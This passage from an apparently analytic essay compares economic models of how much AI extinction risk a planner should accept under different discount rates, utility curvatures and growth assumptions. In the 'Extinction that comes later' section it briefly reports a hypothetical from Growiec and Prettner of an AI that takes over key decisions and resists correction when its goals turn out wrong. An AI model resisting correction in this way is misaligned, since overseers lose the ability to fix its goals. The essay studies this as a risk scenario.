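Suppose AI would bring an immediate singularity with a 3 percent chance of extinction. Two planners accept this estimate and assume ordinary growth of 2 percent, γ = 2 and v = 6. They differ only in their effective discount rates, which are 2 percent and 0.1 percent. *An Extension for EAs* describes roughly this divide, with rates of 2 to 4 percent in American and British policy and below 1 percent among longtermists, who give great weight to the far future.

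| | r = 2% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future without AI | 325 | 6,952 |
| Value with AI if everyone survives | 350 | 7,000 |
| Expected value with a 3% risk of extinction | 339.5 | 6,790 |
| Decision | adopt | refuse |

For the less patient planner, AI is worth about four years of life at today's standard of living, and a 3 percent risk of extinction is an expected loss of less than two. For the patient planner, AI is worth about eight years and the risk is an expected loss of 35. A planner refuses the risk if the pure rate of time preference is below about 0.53 percent. If AI only raises growth to 10 percent a year, the two planners still disagree, because the less patient one accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent and the patient one accepts only up to 0.5 percent.

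More research on AI could still lead the planners to the same choice. Both would adopt if the risk turned out to be below 0.7 percent and refuse if it were above 7.1 percent. Between those thresholds, they could agree on every fact about the technology and still make opposite choices.

A planner who favors nearby generations takes an intermediate position, accepting the gamble only if people in the far future count for very little. Suppose concern for later people starts at its full level and declines towards the level owed to strangers, with the gap shrinking by 2 percent a year. The planner also applies a 0.1 percent discount for background risk. If strangers count one tenth as much as people alive today, the same calculation gives an acceptable risk of 2.7 percent, and the planner narrowly refuses. If strangers count one hundredth as much, the acceptable risk rises to 6.2 percent and the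 planner adopts.

### What happens at exactly zero

When r is exactly zero, future wellbeing is not discounted, so if it stays positive forever, its sum is infinite with or without AI. Even an AI with a 99 percent chance of killing everyone gives infinite expected wellbeing, because 1 percent of infinity is still infinite. Both sides of the condition for adoption are then infinite, and δ* has no defined value.

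Ramsey ran into this problem because he assumed society lasts forever and refused to discount. He got around it by measuring how far people fall short of the highest level of wellbeing the economy can reach, which he called Bliss. If society approaches Bliss fast enough, the total shortfall is finite, and the planner can choose the path that makes it smallest. In Jones's model with γ = 2, Bliss is a utility of 7. Without AI, the shortfall starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 percent a year, which adds up to 50. An immediate singularity removes it. But extinction means a shortfall of 7 every year forever. Any chance of extinction, however small, makes the expected shortfall infinite, so the planner refuses the risk.

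Another method is to compare the two futures over a fixed period and then lengthen it. Over 1,000 years, AI brings a gain of 50 and puts a total of 7,000 at risk, so the acceptable risk is about 0.7 percent. Over 10,000 years it is 0.07 percent, and it keeps falling as the period grows. Jones reaches the same result by letting r approach zero.

All of these methods imply that no extinction risk is acceptable, however small, even in return for infinite wealth. This is as extreme as the opposite result under log utility, where the planner accepts any risk short of certain death. The conclusion also assumes that humanity would otherwise never die out. A small background risk of extinction removes the infinities. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years, and the acceptable risk from AI is again 0.7 percent.

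Nobody knows the background risk to within a factor of ten, and this uncertainty makes a planner more cautious. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent a year. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average in the first case and 100,000 in the second, so its expected lifetime is 50,500 years. Using the average of the two yearly risks would give only about 2,000 years. With an expected lifetime of 50,500 years, the acceptable risk from AI falls to about 0.014 percent, or one in 7,000. The planner's decision then depends mostly on the possibility that humanity becomes very safe. Anyone who thinks such a future is too speculative to guide policy will reject the calculation, as Barnett does when he sets aside effects over billions of years.

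### A long delay for a small reduction in risk

In Jones's model the future is long, but births and deaths alone determine how many people live in it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a much larger future in which civilization spreads through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. He estimated that it contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers around each star ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

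Bostrom concludes from these numbers that utilitarians should simply try to minimize existential risk, even though bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could. Extinction would lose all of the future lives, while a delay would lose only the earliest of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

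The 10-million-year figure depends on there being almost no discounting. If nearly all value comes after settlement, a delay of T years lowers the value of the future by a fraction of about rT, where r is the annual discount rate and rT is small. If survival is otherwise almost certain, avoiding one percentage point of risk is therefore worth a delay of about 0.01/r years. This is 10 million years if r is one in a billion, 10 years if r is 0.1 percent, and four months if r is 3 percent.

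Bostrom says that some discounting would not change his conclusion about how much is lost through delay, and his numbers are large enough to allow for it. But a constant rate of 0.1 percent a year would make most of the future he describes count for almost nothing. Light takes more than 100 million years to cross the supercluster, and at that rate even 10³⁸ lives 90,000 years from now would count for less than one present life. Only stars fairly close to Earth would matter. Stern and Bostrom both reject pure time preference, but Bostrom's argument depends on a future a million times longer than the thousand or so years implied by Stern's allowance for extinction.

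Waiting sacrifices less in Jones's model, because people already live well and keep getting richer while they wait. At r = 0.1 percent, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 70 units of utility, more than the 47.6 units that a singularity would bring, so a planner would give up AI forever if that were the only way to remove the risk. But a planner who refuses today's AI can still adopt a safer one later. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety research can reduce the risk no further, and only then apply the cutoff. A patient planner loses little by waiting, though how long to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls.

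Whether safety ranks above speed also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom favors safety less strongly if we care mainly about people already alive, because many of them would die of old age during a long delay.

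## The case for speed without discounting

A planner who rejects pure time preference can still favor rapid AI adoption, because delay can also do lasting damage, which a patient planner counts in full. While society waits, people die of diseases that AI might cure, other dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics continue, and slower growth leaves later generations poorer. With near-zero discounting, the strength of these arguments depends largely on whether the benefits of speed last as long as the loss from extinction.

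### Longer lives

Jones considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2 and an immediate singularity, this raises the maximum acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 30.4 percent. Wealth has little effect on this result, since the cutoff is still 29 percent if AI raises growth to 10 percent instead of bringing a singularity. The utility from consumption is bounded and soon nears its limit. Extra years of life have no such limit, and Jones says they are "in the same units" as extinction risk.

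Patience strengthens this argument. Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45 percent, which reduces the acceptable risk to 3.1 percent if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. To see why, write r₀ for the effective discount rate without AI and r₁ for the rate with AI. Jones's formula for a singularity is then

δ* = 1 − r₁/r₀ + 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] × r₁/[r₀ + (γ − 1)g₀]

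The effective discount rate includes the death rate because deaths reduce the number of people alive later. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55 percent to 0.05 percent, which makes the future about 11 times as valuable. The first part of the formula, 1 − 0.05/0.55, gives 91 percent, and wealth adds only 0.3 percentage points. With Jones's baseline discounting, the effective discount rate falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, so the first part gives 25 percent.

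The table applies the formula with γ = 2.

| ρ − b | Effective rate without AI | Effective rate with longer lives | δ*, wealth only | δ*, wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 52% |
| −0.25% | 0.75% | 0.25% | 3.9% | 68% |
| −0.45% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 3.1% | 91% |
| Limit at −0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 2.9% | 100% |

If the birth rate is 1 percent, which keeps the population constant without AI, the last row corresponds to a ρ of 0.5 percent. A planner who used Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent would assign infinite value to the future with AI and accept any risk short of certain extinction.

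These extreme results come from population growth. Jones keeps births at a fixed percentage of the population, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Although each person lives only twice as long, an extra half a percentage point of growth a year means 65 percent more people after a century, 12 times as many after 500 years and about 150 times as many after 1,000 years.

Jones therefore checks a case in which the number of births stays fixed. If N people are born each year and live for L years, total wellbeing per year, without discounting, is

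W = (1 − δ) · N · L · u(c)

Doubling L only doubles the population, so the planner accepts a risk of at most 50 percent. With discounting and no change in consumption, the acceptable risk becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(ρ + m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates without and with AI. People would accept the same risk for themselves if they discounted their own future wellbeing at ρ. Longer lives can therefore justify some risk without a growing population, but not a 91 percent risk.

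This argument does depend on AI being the only way to extend life that far. Jones assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate within a century, AI would bring that improvement forward but put all later generations at risk. The table holds consumption and the number of births fixed.

| When mortality would halve without AI | δ*, ρ = 3% | δ*, ρ = 1% | δ*, ρ = 0.1% |
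|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.5% | 25% | 45% |
| After 100 years | 11.9% | 16% | 4.3% |

If medicine would catch up, the most patient planner again accepts the least risk.

Another objection is that Jones's main calculation values extra people as much as survival. Deaths enter his formula only through population growth, so raising the birth rate by half a point would justify the same gamble as lowering the death rate by that much. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, harsimony (2024) points out that the acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth after AI, until the planner accepts near-certain extinction. If AI raises population growth from 1 percent to 2 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 52 percent.

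harsimony then tries making each additional person count for less as the population grows. One version lowers the cutoff to 8 percent, because at today's population extra people add almost nothing. Another version, which uses the logarithm of population, gives 36 percent, but it sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so this version gives no weight to the people alive at the start, and its answer depends on the units.

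Total utilitarianism can also undervalue longer lives. If births fell by half as lifespans doubled, the population would stay the same, and a total utilitarian would see no gain. Someone who thinks an early death is bad for the person who dies would disagree, and could use the fixed-births calculation without caring about population size.

### The danger of standing still

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the world is unsafe even without AI, because dangerous technologies already exist. Refusing AI would leave society exposed to this danger, which they call state risk. It builds up with time, so a society that spends twice as long with the same weapons and defenses runs about twice the risk.

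Suppose technology advances through a series of levels, each with its own yearly chance of catastrophe, or hazard. Cumulative risk is

X = sum over all levels of (yearly hazard × years spent at that level)

and the probability of surviving is e^(−X). If society faces a hazard of 0.1 percent for 50 years, then 0.5 percent for 40 years, and is safe afterward, X is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, which gives a 78 percent chance of survival. Moving through the same levels twice as fast halves X and raises the chance to 88 percent.

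Stopping is the worst choice in this model. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent over 1,000 years and approaches certainty over longer periods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, so a civilization that solved its man-made risks could last a very long time.

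Faster progress helps only if technology eventually makes the world safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, X is infinite and a temporary acceleration can't prevent the catastrophe. A long future is possible only if the danger is temporary, and in that case the best response in this model is to get through it quickly.

A patient planner can therefore prefer speed even if consumption and lifespans stay the same. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, and society must pass through 20 years at 1 percent a year before reaching permanent safety. It can enter this dangerous period now or in 30 years. Waiting adds 30 years of today's risk and lowers the chance of survival from 81.9 percent to 79.5 percent. A planner with ρ = 0.1 percent enters now, while one with ρ = 3 percent waits, because waiting moves the worst danger into years that count for much less. The choice switches at a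 ρ of just under 0.5 percent. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the general point that concern for the short term can motivate slowing technology.

### Richer societies buy more safety

The simple model doesn't explain why advanced technology should become safe. Aschenbrenner argues that people spend more on safety as they grow richer. In *Securing Posterity*, a popular essay in Works in Progress, he says that people sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago, because they are richer and value life more. On this account, risk first rises and then falls, an inverted U called a Kuznets curve after Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that income inequality follows this pattern as countries develop.

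Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this as a choice about how much of its potential consumption society gives up for safety. If A is potential consumption and x is the share that people actually consume, the yearly hazard is proportional to

A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so society can keep its old standard of living, spend all the gains from new technology on safety, and end up safer. A poor society consumes everything. As it grows richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable and survival more valuable, so it starts to cut x.

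Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the hazard doesn't fall fast enough. If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption remains so attractive that people never give up enough of it, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. High curvature makes a patient planner reluctant to gamble for wealth, but it also makes a rich society willing to give up consumption for safety.

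Patience and growth both increase safety spending. A lower ρ makes the future more valuable, and a richer society gives up less wellbeing for each dollar it spends on protection. With γ = 1.5 and the other values in the main simulation, once society is rich, halving ρ has about the same effect on the share people spend on safety as 23 years of growth at 2 percent. A government that discounts heavily would therefore still protect the future if its citizens became rich enough.

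In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and ρ is 2 percent. The hazard begins to fall after about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 65 percent. A ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

This benefit would justify only a small risk from AI. If AI caused the ten-year leap, a one-time extinction risk of about 1.1 percent would cancel the improvement in survival. If AI removed all later risk, it would improve the odds of survival as long as its own extinction risk was below 35 percent. The case for accepting AI as protection therefore depends much more on whether it would end other dangers than on how many years of progress it would save.

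### When speed itself is dangerous

AI may be most dangerous when companies train and release a new system whose behavior nobody yet understands. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. It comes from moving to a new technology, so a society that stops inventing has none. State risk comes from living with a technology after adopting it.

The effect of speed on total transition risk depends on how much the yearly hazard rises with speed. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the length of the transition, so the total risk stays the same. Jones's models work this way because each advance carries a fixed risk whenever it happens. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and doubles the total risk. Running several dangerous experiments at once could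 have this effect if it leaves less time to learn from each one.

Better protection can offset some of the extra danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society has started paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2, the limit is 5 if γ is 1.5 and 3 if γ is 2. But this generous limit depends on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. Safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy doesn't fit that assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that other plausible models could lead to a different result.

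When both kinds of risk are present, the safest growth rate may lie between zero and the highest possible rate. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the risk-minimizing rate is typically positive and "may easily be high." Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. In a passage from the same version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they write that the rate "remains positive" as long as there is "any state risk at all."

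### The growth rate a patient planner would choose

As ρ falls towards zero, a planner might seem bound to choose zero growth, since extinction becomes so costly. With state risk, that is wrong. If γ is above 1, any positive growth rate eventually brings people close to the utility ceiling. For a very patient planner, the value of the future is then approximately

probability of survival × ceiling on utility / ρ

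Faster growth brings prosperity sooner, but this gain stays finite while the value of survival rises without limit. The planner therefore chooses the growth rate that gives the best chance of survival, and considers consumption only when several rates give the same chance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the world becomes safe once technology has advanced about sevenfold. Until then, state risk is 0.1 percent a year, and transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate, reaching another 0.1 percent a year when growth is 4 percent. The total chance of extinction is 9.5 percent if growth is 4 percent, and 11.8 percent if growth is 2 or 8 percent. With γ = 2 and v = 6, a planner with ρ = 2 percent prefers growth of about 4.5 percent, because faster growth brings wealth sooner. A planner with ρ = 0.1 percent prefers growth just above 4 percent.

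The safest growth rate could also be lower than today's. If transition risk in the example were 16 times as high, the safest rate would be 1 percent, half the rate that Jones assumes without AI. 2PM claims that when danger already exists, slowing technological progress usually makes civilization more likely to fail. A slowdown could still be the safer choice, although stopping growth entirely would not be, because the safest rate is positive.

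If all risk comes from transitions, a patient planner may not choose the safest path. Stopping forever would avoid every future risk, but it would keep people at today's standard of living for as long as humanity lasts. With γ = 2, escaping that stagnation is worth an extinction risk of up to one in seven, however low ρ is. Patience leads to the risk-minimizing growth rate only if the safest path also makes people rich eventually.

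### What this says about AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model does not separate AI from other technology. It combines all technology, including vaccines, weapons, monitoring and defenses, in a single index, so acceleration means that everything advances faster together. Accelerating AI alone could have a very different effect. They give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while protections improve at a fixed pace. Slow enough technological progress leaves a chance of survival, but speeding it up makes a catastrophe certain.

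The stronger results also assume that policy is optimal, meaning society spends on safety until another dollar would do as much good if people consumed it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy falls far short of this, even at conventional discount rates. The prisoner's dilemma between AI companies is one reason to expect this shortfall, and growth doesn't make rivals cooperate, even though it makes a society more able to pay for protection.

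The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether risk would follow a Kuznets curve. According to a summary of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aschenbrenner's 2020 model tied risk to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, so a society could cut its consumption without becoming much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their newer model is robust to this criticism because it ties risk to technology as well. The newer model still assumes that giving up consumption can reduce the risk from any technology, however advanced.

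Another objection, suggested by a commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that the argument for speed fails if present risk is low and the peak risk from advanced AI is very high. But if society has to cross the peak anyway, and all the danger is state risk, crossing faster is still safer, however high the peak is. The objection is stronger if people can lower the peak first. The commenter proposes spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth, which would reduce the danger at each level of technology.

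Gan applies the distinction between the two kinds of risk to AI development, calling transition risk "step hazard". In his scenario, one policy limits the computing power that companies can use to improve AI and lengthens the most dangerous period from 18 to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the policy raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems operate for longer. In ten versions of the model with different assumptions about how safety research works, the policy lowers the probability by 15 to 71 percentage points. These figures come from forecasters' judgments, but they show how much the argument against slowing AI depends on what people do with the extra time.

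Some readers have taken the growth argument much further. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter essay on the 2024 version, ends with the claim that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all." Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner. They favor safety measures that target particular dangers without much slowing of overall technological progress.

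### Compounding growth

In his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people in the distant future matter nearly as much as people today, and that society should therefore seek the highest sustainable rate of economic growth, within limits set by human rights. His measure of wealth includes leisure and the quality of the environment. An extra percentage point of annual growth makes people 2.7 times as rich after a century as they would otherwise have been, and 7.4 times as rich after two. Without discounting, those later gains count in full and can outweigh almost any one-time benefit today.

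Cowen doesn't trade survival for growth, since growth has to be sustainable and stops if civilization collapses. Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, has also promoted the argument that growth reduces danger. Its post *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) recommended an essay by Aschenbrenner, and its post *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) recommended the latest version of Aschenbrenner's paper with Trammell.

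Whether compounding growth could justify an extinction risk depends on what extra wealth does for people who are already rich. Suppose AI raises growth from 2 percent to 3 percent a year, with v = 6 and no effect on mortality. The acceptable one-time risk is:

| Value of extra wealth | r = 2% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Log utility, growth never stops | 6.7% | 28% |
| Log utility, growth stops at 1,000 times today's consumption | 6.5% | 2.7% |
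| γ = 2, growth never stops | 1.5% | 0.2% |

With log utility and endless growth, the benefit keeps increasing, so a patient planner accepts much more risk than an impatient one. With γ = 2, the patient planner accepts less risk because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, the benefits of faster consumption growth come mainly in the short run, while a catastrophe is permanent.

Physical limits weaken the argument even with log utility. Growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would multiply consumption by about 10⁸⁷, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. If growth has to stop somewhere, faster growth reaches the limit sooner but doesn't raise it. A planner who gives full weight to the years after that point has little reason to risk extinction to get there early.

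## How risk aversion and the timing of harm change the effect of discounting

When AI makes an economy grow faster, patience can make a planner either bolder or more cautious. The direction depends partly on γ, the curvature of utility, and partly on when extinction would happen. Economists also call γ risk aversion, because someone who values extra consumption much less as they get richer won't risk much to get more. Timing matters because discounting reduces the weight given to a distant catastrophe but not to an immediate one.

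### Immediate extinction and gradual growth

In one of Jones's cases, AI raises growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. With log utility and today's consumption set to 1, a person's utility after t years of growth at rate g is v + gt. Adding this up over time at the effective discount rate r gives

U(g) = v/r + g/r²

The first term is the value of living at today's standard forever, and the second is the value that growth adds. The maximum acceptable risk then simplifies to

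δ* = (g_AI − g₀)/(v·r + g_AI)

where g_AI and g₀ are the growth rates with and without AI. Lowering r always raises δ*, because r appears only in the denominator. With v = 6 and r = 2 percent, the future is worth 350 without AI and 550 with it, so δ* is 36 percent. At r = 0.1 percent the two values are 26,000 and 106,000, and δ* is 75 percent. The lower rate makes today's standard of living worth 20 times as much, but it makes growth worth 400 times as much, because the benefits of growth keep increasing.

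When γ is 2, the value of a future is 7/r − 1/(r + g). Comparing the futures with and without AI as before, for any γ above 1, leads to

δ* = r/(r + (γ − 1)g₀) × (g_AI − g₀)/(v·r + [1 + (γ − 1)v]·g_AI)

The first fraction is the share of the benefit that ordinary growth would not deliver, and it shrinks as r falls, as it does for a singularity. The second fraction grows as r falls, because a more patient planner gives more weight to benefits that take decades to arrive. With log utility the first fraction is always 1, so only the second changes with r. When γ is above 1, the two fractions move in opposite directions, and δ* first rises and then falls as the planner becomes more patient.

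The table gives δ* for v = 6, calculated from Jones's assumptions. The values match his published cutoffs at r = 2 percent for γ = 2 and γ = 3.

| Effective discount rate (r) | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 36% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

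A very impatient planner refuses most risks because death would come now and the growth would come later. A planner who counts only the coming year would accept an extinction risk of less than 0.7 percent, because AI-driven growth would make people about 4 percent richer on average over that year, adding 0.04 units of utility to a year worth 6. With γ = 2, a planner who counted the next hundred years equally would accept up to 4.8 percent, since AI would have time to make people much richer. Over a thousand years, the planner would accept only up to 0.6 percent, because ordinary growth would have made people rich for most of that time anyway.

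With γ = 2, the acceptable risk is highest when r is 4.8 percent. A planner with r = 10 percent and one with r = 2.3 percent would both accept a risk of up to 5.1 percent, although the first is worried about waiting for the benefits and the second is more worried about losing the future. The rate at which the peak occurs is

r = √[(γ − 1) · g₀ · g_AI · (1 + (γ − 1)v)/v]

Faster AI-driven growth moves the peak in acceptable risk to a higher rate of time preference, because the benefits arrive soon enough to matter even to an impatient planner. If growth with AI is 30 percent, the peak for γ = 2 is at 8.4 percent. An immediate singularity removes the peak, so greater patience always lowers the acceptable risk. If the economy would not grow without AI, the peak moves to zero and greater patience always raises the acceptable risk, though never above one in seven.

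At market-based rates, γ affects the acceptable risk much more than the discount rate does. With γ = 1.5, varying r between 1 and 5 percent changes the acceptable risk by less than two percentage points.

The result for log utility again depends on growth never stopping. If growth stops at 1,000 times today's consumption, the acceptable risk is 11 percent at r = 10 percent, 28 percent at r = 2 percent and 7 percent at r = 0.1 percent. A limit on consumption therefore has much the same effect as a limit on utility. Log utility is a special case even when consumption has no limit. At γ = 1.01, the acceptable risk peaks at 62 percent when r is about 0.2 percent, then falls towards zero as r falls further.

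### A wider range of discount rates

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider a wider range of discount rates than Jones does. They study an AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people and would take over the important decisions. Growth would then depend on how quickly society or the AI could build more computers and robots. Computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30 percent a year, and they treat economic growth of 30 percent a year as an optimistic case. Without this AI, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. Their main results leave out population growth, so r equals ρ.

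The table shows the largest immediate extinction risk that the planner in the paper's 2026 revision would accept in return for 30 percent growth.

| ρ | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

Growiec and Prettner write that patience makes the planner tolerate more risk. Their figures support this for log utility, but with γ = 1.5 the most patient planner accepts less than a third of the risk that planners using market-based rates accept. The highest acceptable risk is about the same at rates of 3 percent and 5 percent because it peaks between them, at about 3.6 percent.

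In another case, γ = 0.7, which makes utility grow exponentially along with consumption. If utility grows at least as fast as the planner discounts it, the future has infinite value. At ρ = 1 percent, this happens with AI but not without it, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. At ρ = 0.2 percent, both futures have infinite value, so the model does not determine how much risk to accept.

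The revised paper has two misprints. One sentence gives the limit for γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent as 0.0028 percent, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28 percent. The table's entry for γ = 1.5, ρ = 1 percent and 5 percent growth should be about 0.11 percent, but it repeats the value for 10 percent growth, 0.17 percent.

### Why the cutoffs differ so much

With γ = 2 and ρ = 3 percent, Growiec and Prettner's planner refuses any risk above about one in 87,000. Putting their growth rates into Jones's model gives a limit of nearly 8 percent. Both models use the same kind of utility curve, but the value of a year of life differs between them.

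Jones adjusts the constant in his utility function to keep v at 6 for every γ. Growiec and Prettner use

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

which has no adjustable constant. Utility is zero when C equals 1, and they interpret this point as the minimum consumption needed to stay alive. The value of a life-year follows from the formula:

v = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1)

With log utility, v is the logarithm of C. The published cutoffs imply that C is about 47,000 today, which looks like an American's annual consumption in dollars. If so, people in the model can survive on one dollar a year, and life is worth living on anything more.

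This assumption has little effect with log utility, because the logarithm of 47,000 is only 10.8. With higher γ, it makes life extremely valuable compared with consumption. The next table shows the implied values and what would happen if v were 6, keeping ρ at 3 percent and growth at 30 percent with AI and 1.75 percent without it. The last column is calculated from the general formula for δ*.

| γ | Value of a life-year implied by Growiec and Prettner, in years of consumption | Their δ* | δ* if v = 6 |
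|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

If a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, people would give up about 1 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-43,000 chance of losing a year of life. At Jones's value, they would give up that much only if the chance were about one in 600. A year of life would be worth about $20 million with γ = 1.5 and $2.2 billion with γ = 2, compared with Jones's $250,000.

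The results are very sensitive to the minimum level of consumption, which is hard to know. If survival required $1,000 a year, C would be 47 instead of 47,000. The acceptable risk would rise from 0.28 percent to about 9 percent with γ = 1.5, and from 0.0012 percent to about 1.2 percent with γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would usually reject AI unless it was almost completely safe. That conclusion depends heavily on the consumption level at which they set utility to zero. With v = 6, the planner is still cautious, but the acceptable risks are within the range that AI researchers discuss.

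The value of a life-year hardly changes the effect of patience, though. With γ = 1.5 and v = 6, lowering ρ from 5 percent to 0.2 percent cuts the acceptable risk from 16 percent to 4.3 percent. In Growiec and Prettner's table, it falls by nearly the same proportion, from 0.28 percent to 0.08 percent.

Growiec and Prettner point out that in their model, as in Jones's, the single number γ describes both how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another and how willing they are to gamble with human survival. This is a problem because the two attitudes may have little to do with each other. Someone could be happy to save heavily for a richer old age and still refuse to risk extinction for any amount of wealth. More complex utility functions can separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to timing, but Growiec and Prettner leave this to later work. They suggest that low values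 of γ may describe the people who will actually decide, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, who seem from their careers to be unusually willing to take risks.

### Extinction that comes later

If AI kills everyone, it might do so long after adoption. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that takes over with goals that suit people well, but resists correction when those goals later turn out to be wrong. It might pollute the environment in ways that nobody understood at first, or discover a technology that lets it stop providing something people need. In these cases, people could enjoy decades of rapid growth before the catastrophe.

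To isolate the effect of timing, Growiec and Prettner assume that extinction is certain and calculate how long after adoption it would have to happen for the planner to be indifferent between adopting AI and doing without it. If it happened any earlier, the planner would refuse AI. With γ = 1.5 and 30 percent growth, this break-even time is 118 years at ρ = 5 percent, 196 years at 3 percent and 3,567 years at 0.2 percent. The other figures in the table are calculations from their equations.

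| ρ | Earliest acceptable extinction, log utility | Earliest acceptable extinction, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 years | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 85 years | 613 years |
| 3% | 42 years | 196 years |
| 5% | 30 years | 118 years |

When extinction would come later, a more patient planner is more demanding, even with log utility. The planner receives the benefits of AI before the loss, so discounting shrinks the loss more than the benefits. When extinction would be immediate, discounting shrinks the benefits but doesn't change the date of the loss. With log utility and ρ = 5 percent, the planner would refuse an AI that had a 35 percent chance of killing everyone today, but would accept one that was certain to kill everyone in 31 years.

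For γ = 1.5 there is a simple link between the two kinds of limit. After several decades of rapid growth, utility is close to its ceiling and barely changes from year to year. Extinction at year T then destroys a share of about e^(−ρT) of the future's discounted value. The planner is indifferent when this share equals the immediate risk that he or she would accept, so

T ≈ ln(1/δ*)/ρ

At ρ = 3 percent, δ* is 0.28 percent and ln(1/δ*) is about 5.9, which gives 196 years. The date depends on δ* only through its logarithm, so the value of a life-year affects the date much less than it affects the acceptable risk. If v were 6 instead of 430, the dates would be shorter, at 38 years for ρ = 5 percent, 63 years for 3 percent and about 1,570 years for 0.2 percent, but the most patient planner would still require about 40 times as long as the least patient one.

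A real danger would be uncertain as well as delayed. Growiec and Prettner therefore calculate the largest acceptable chance that AI will cause extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction. With 30 percent growth they find:

| ρ | Log utility | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 89% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 84% | 0.35% |
| 3% | any | 1.2% |
| 5% | any | 3.3% |

If the catastrophe comes in 50 years instead of immediately, the figures for γ = 1.5 no longer level off at higher rates. At ρ = 5 percent, the delay raises the acceptable chance from 0.28 percent to 3.3 percent, because an impatient planner cares much less about a catastrophe that far away. The delay changes almost nothing for the most patient planner, since 50 years is a small part of the future at stake.

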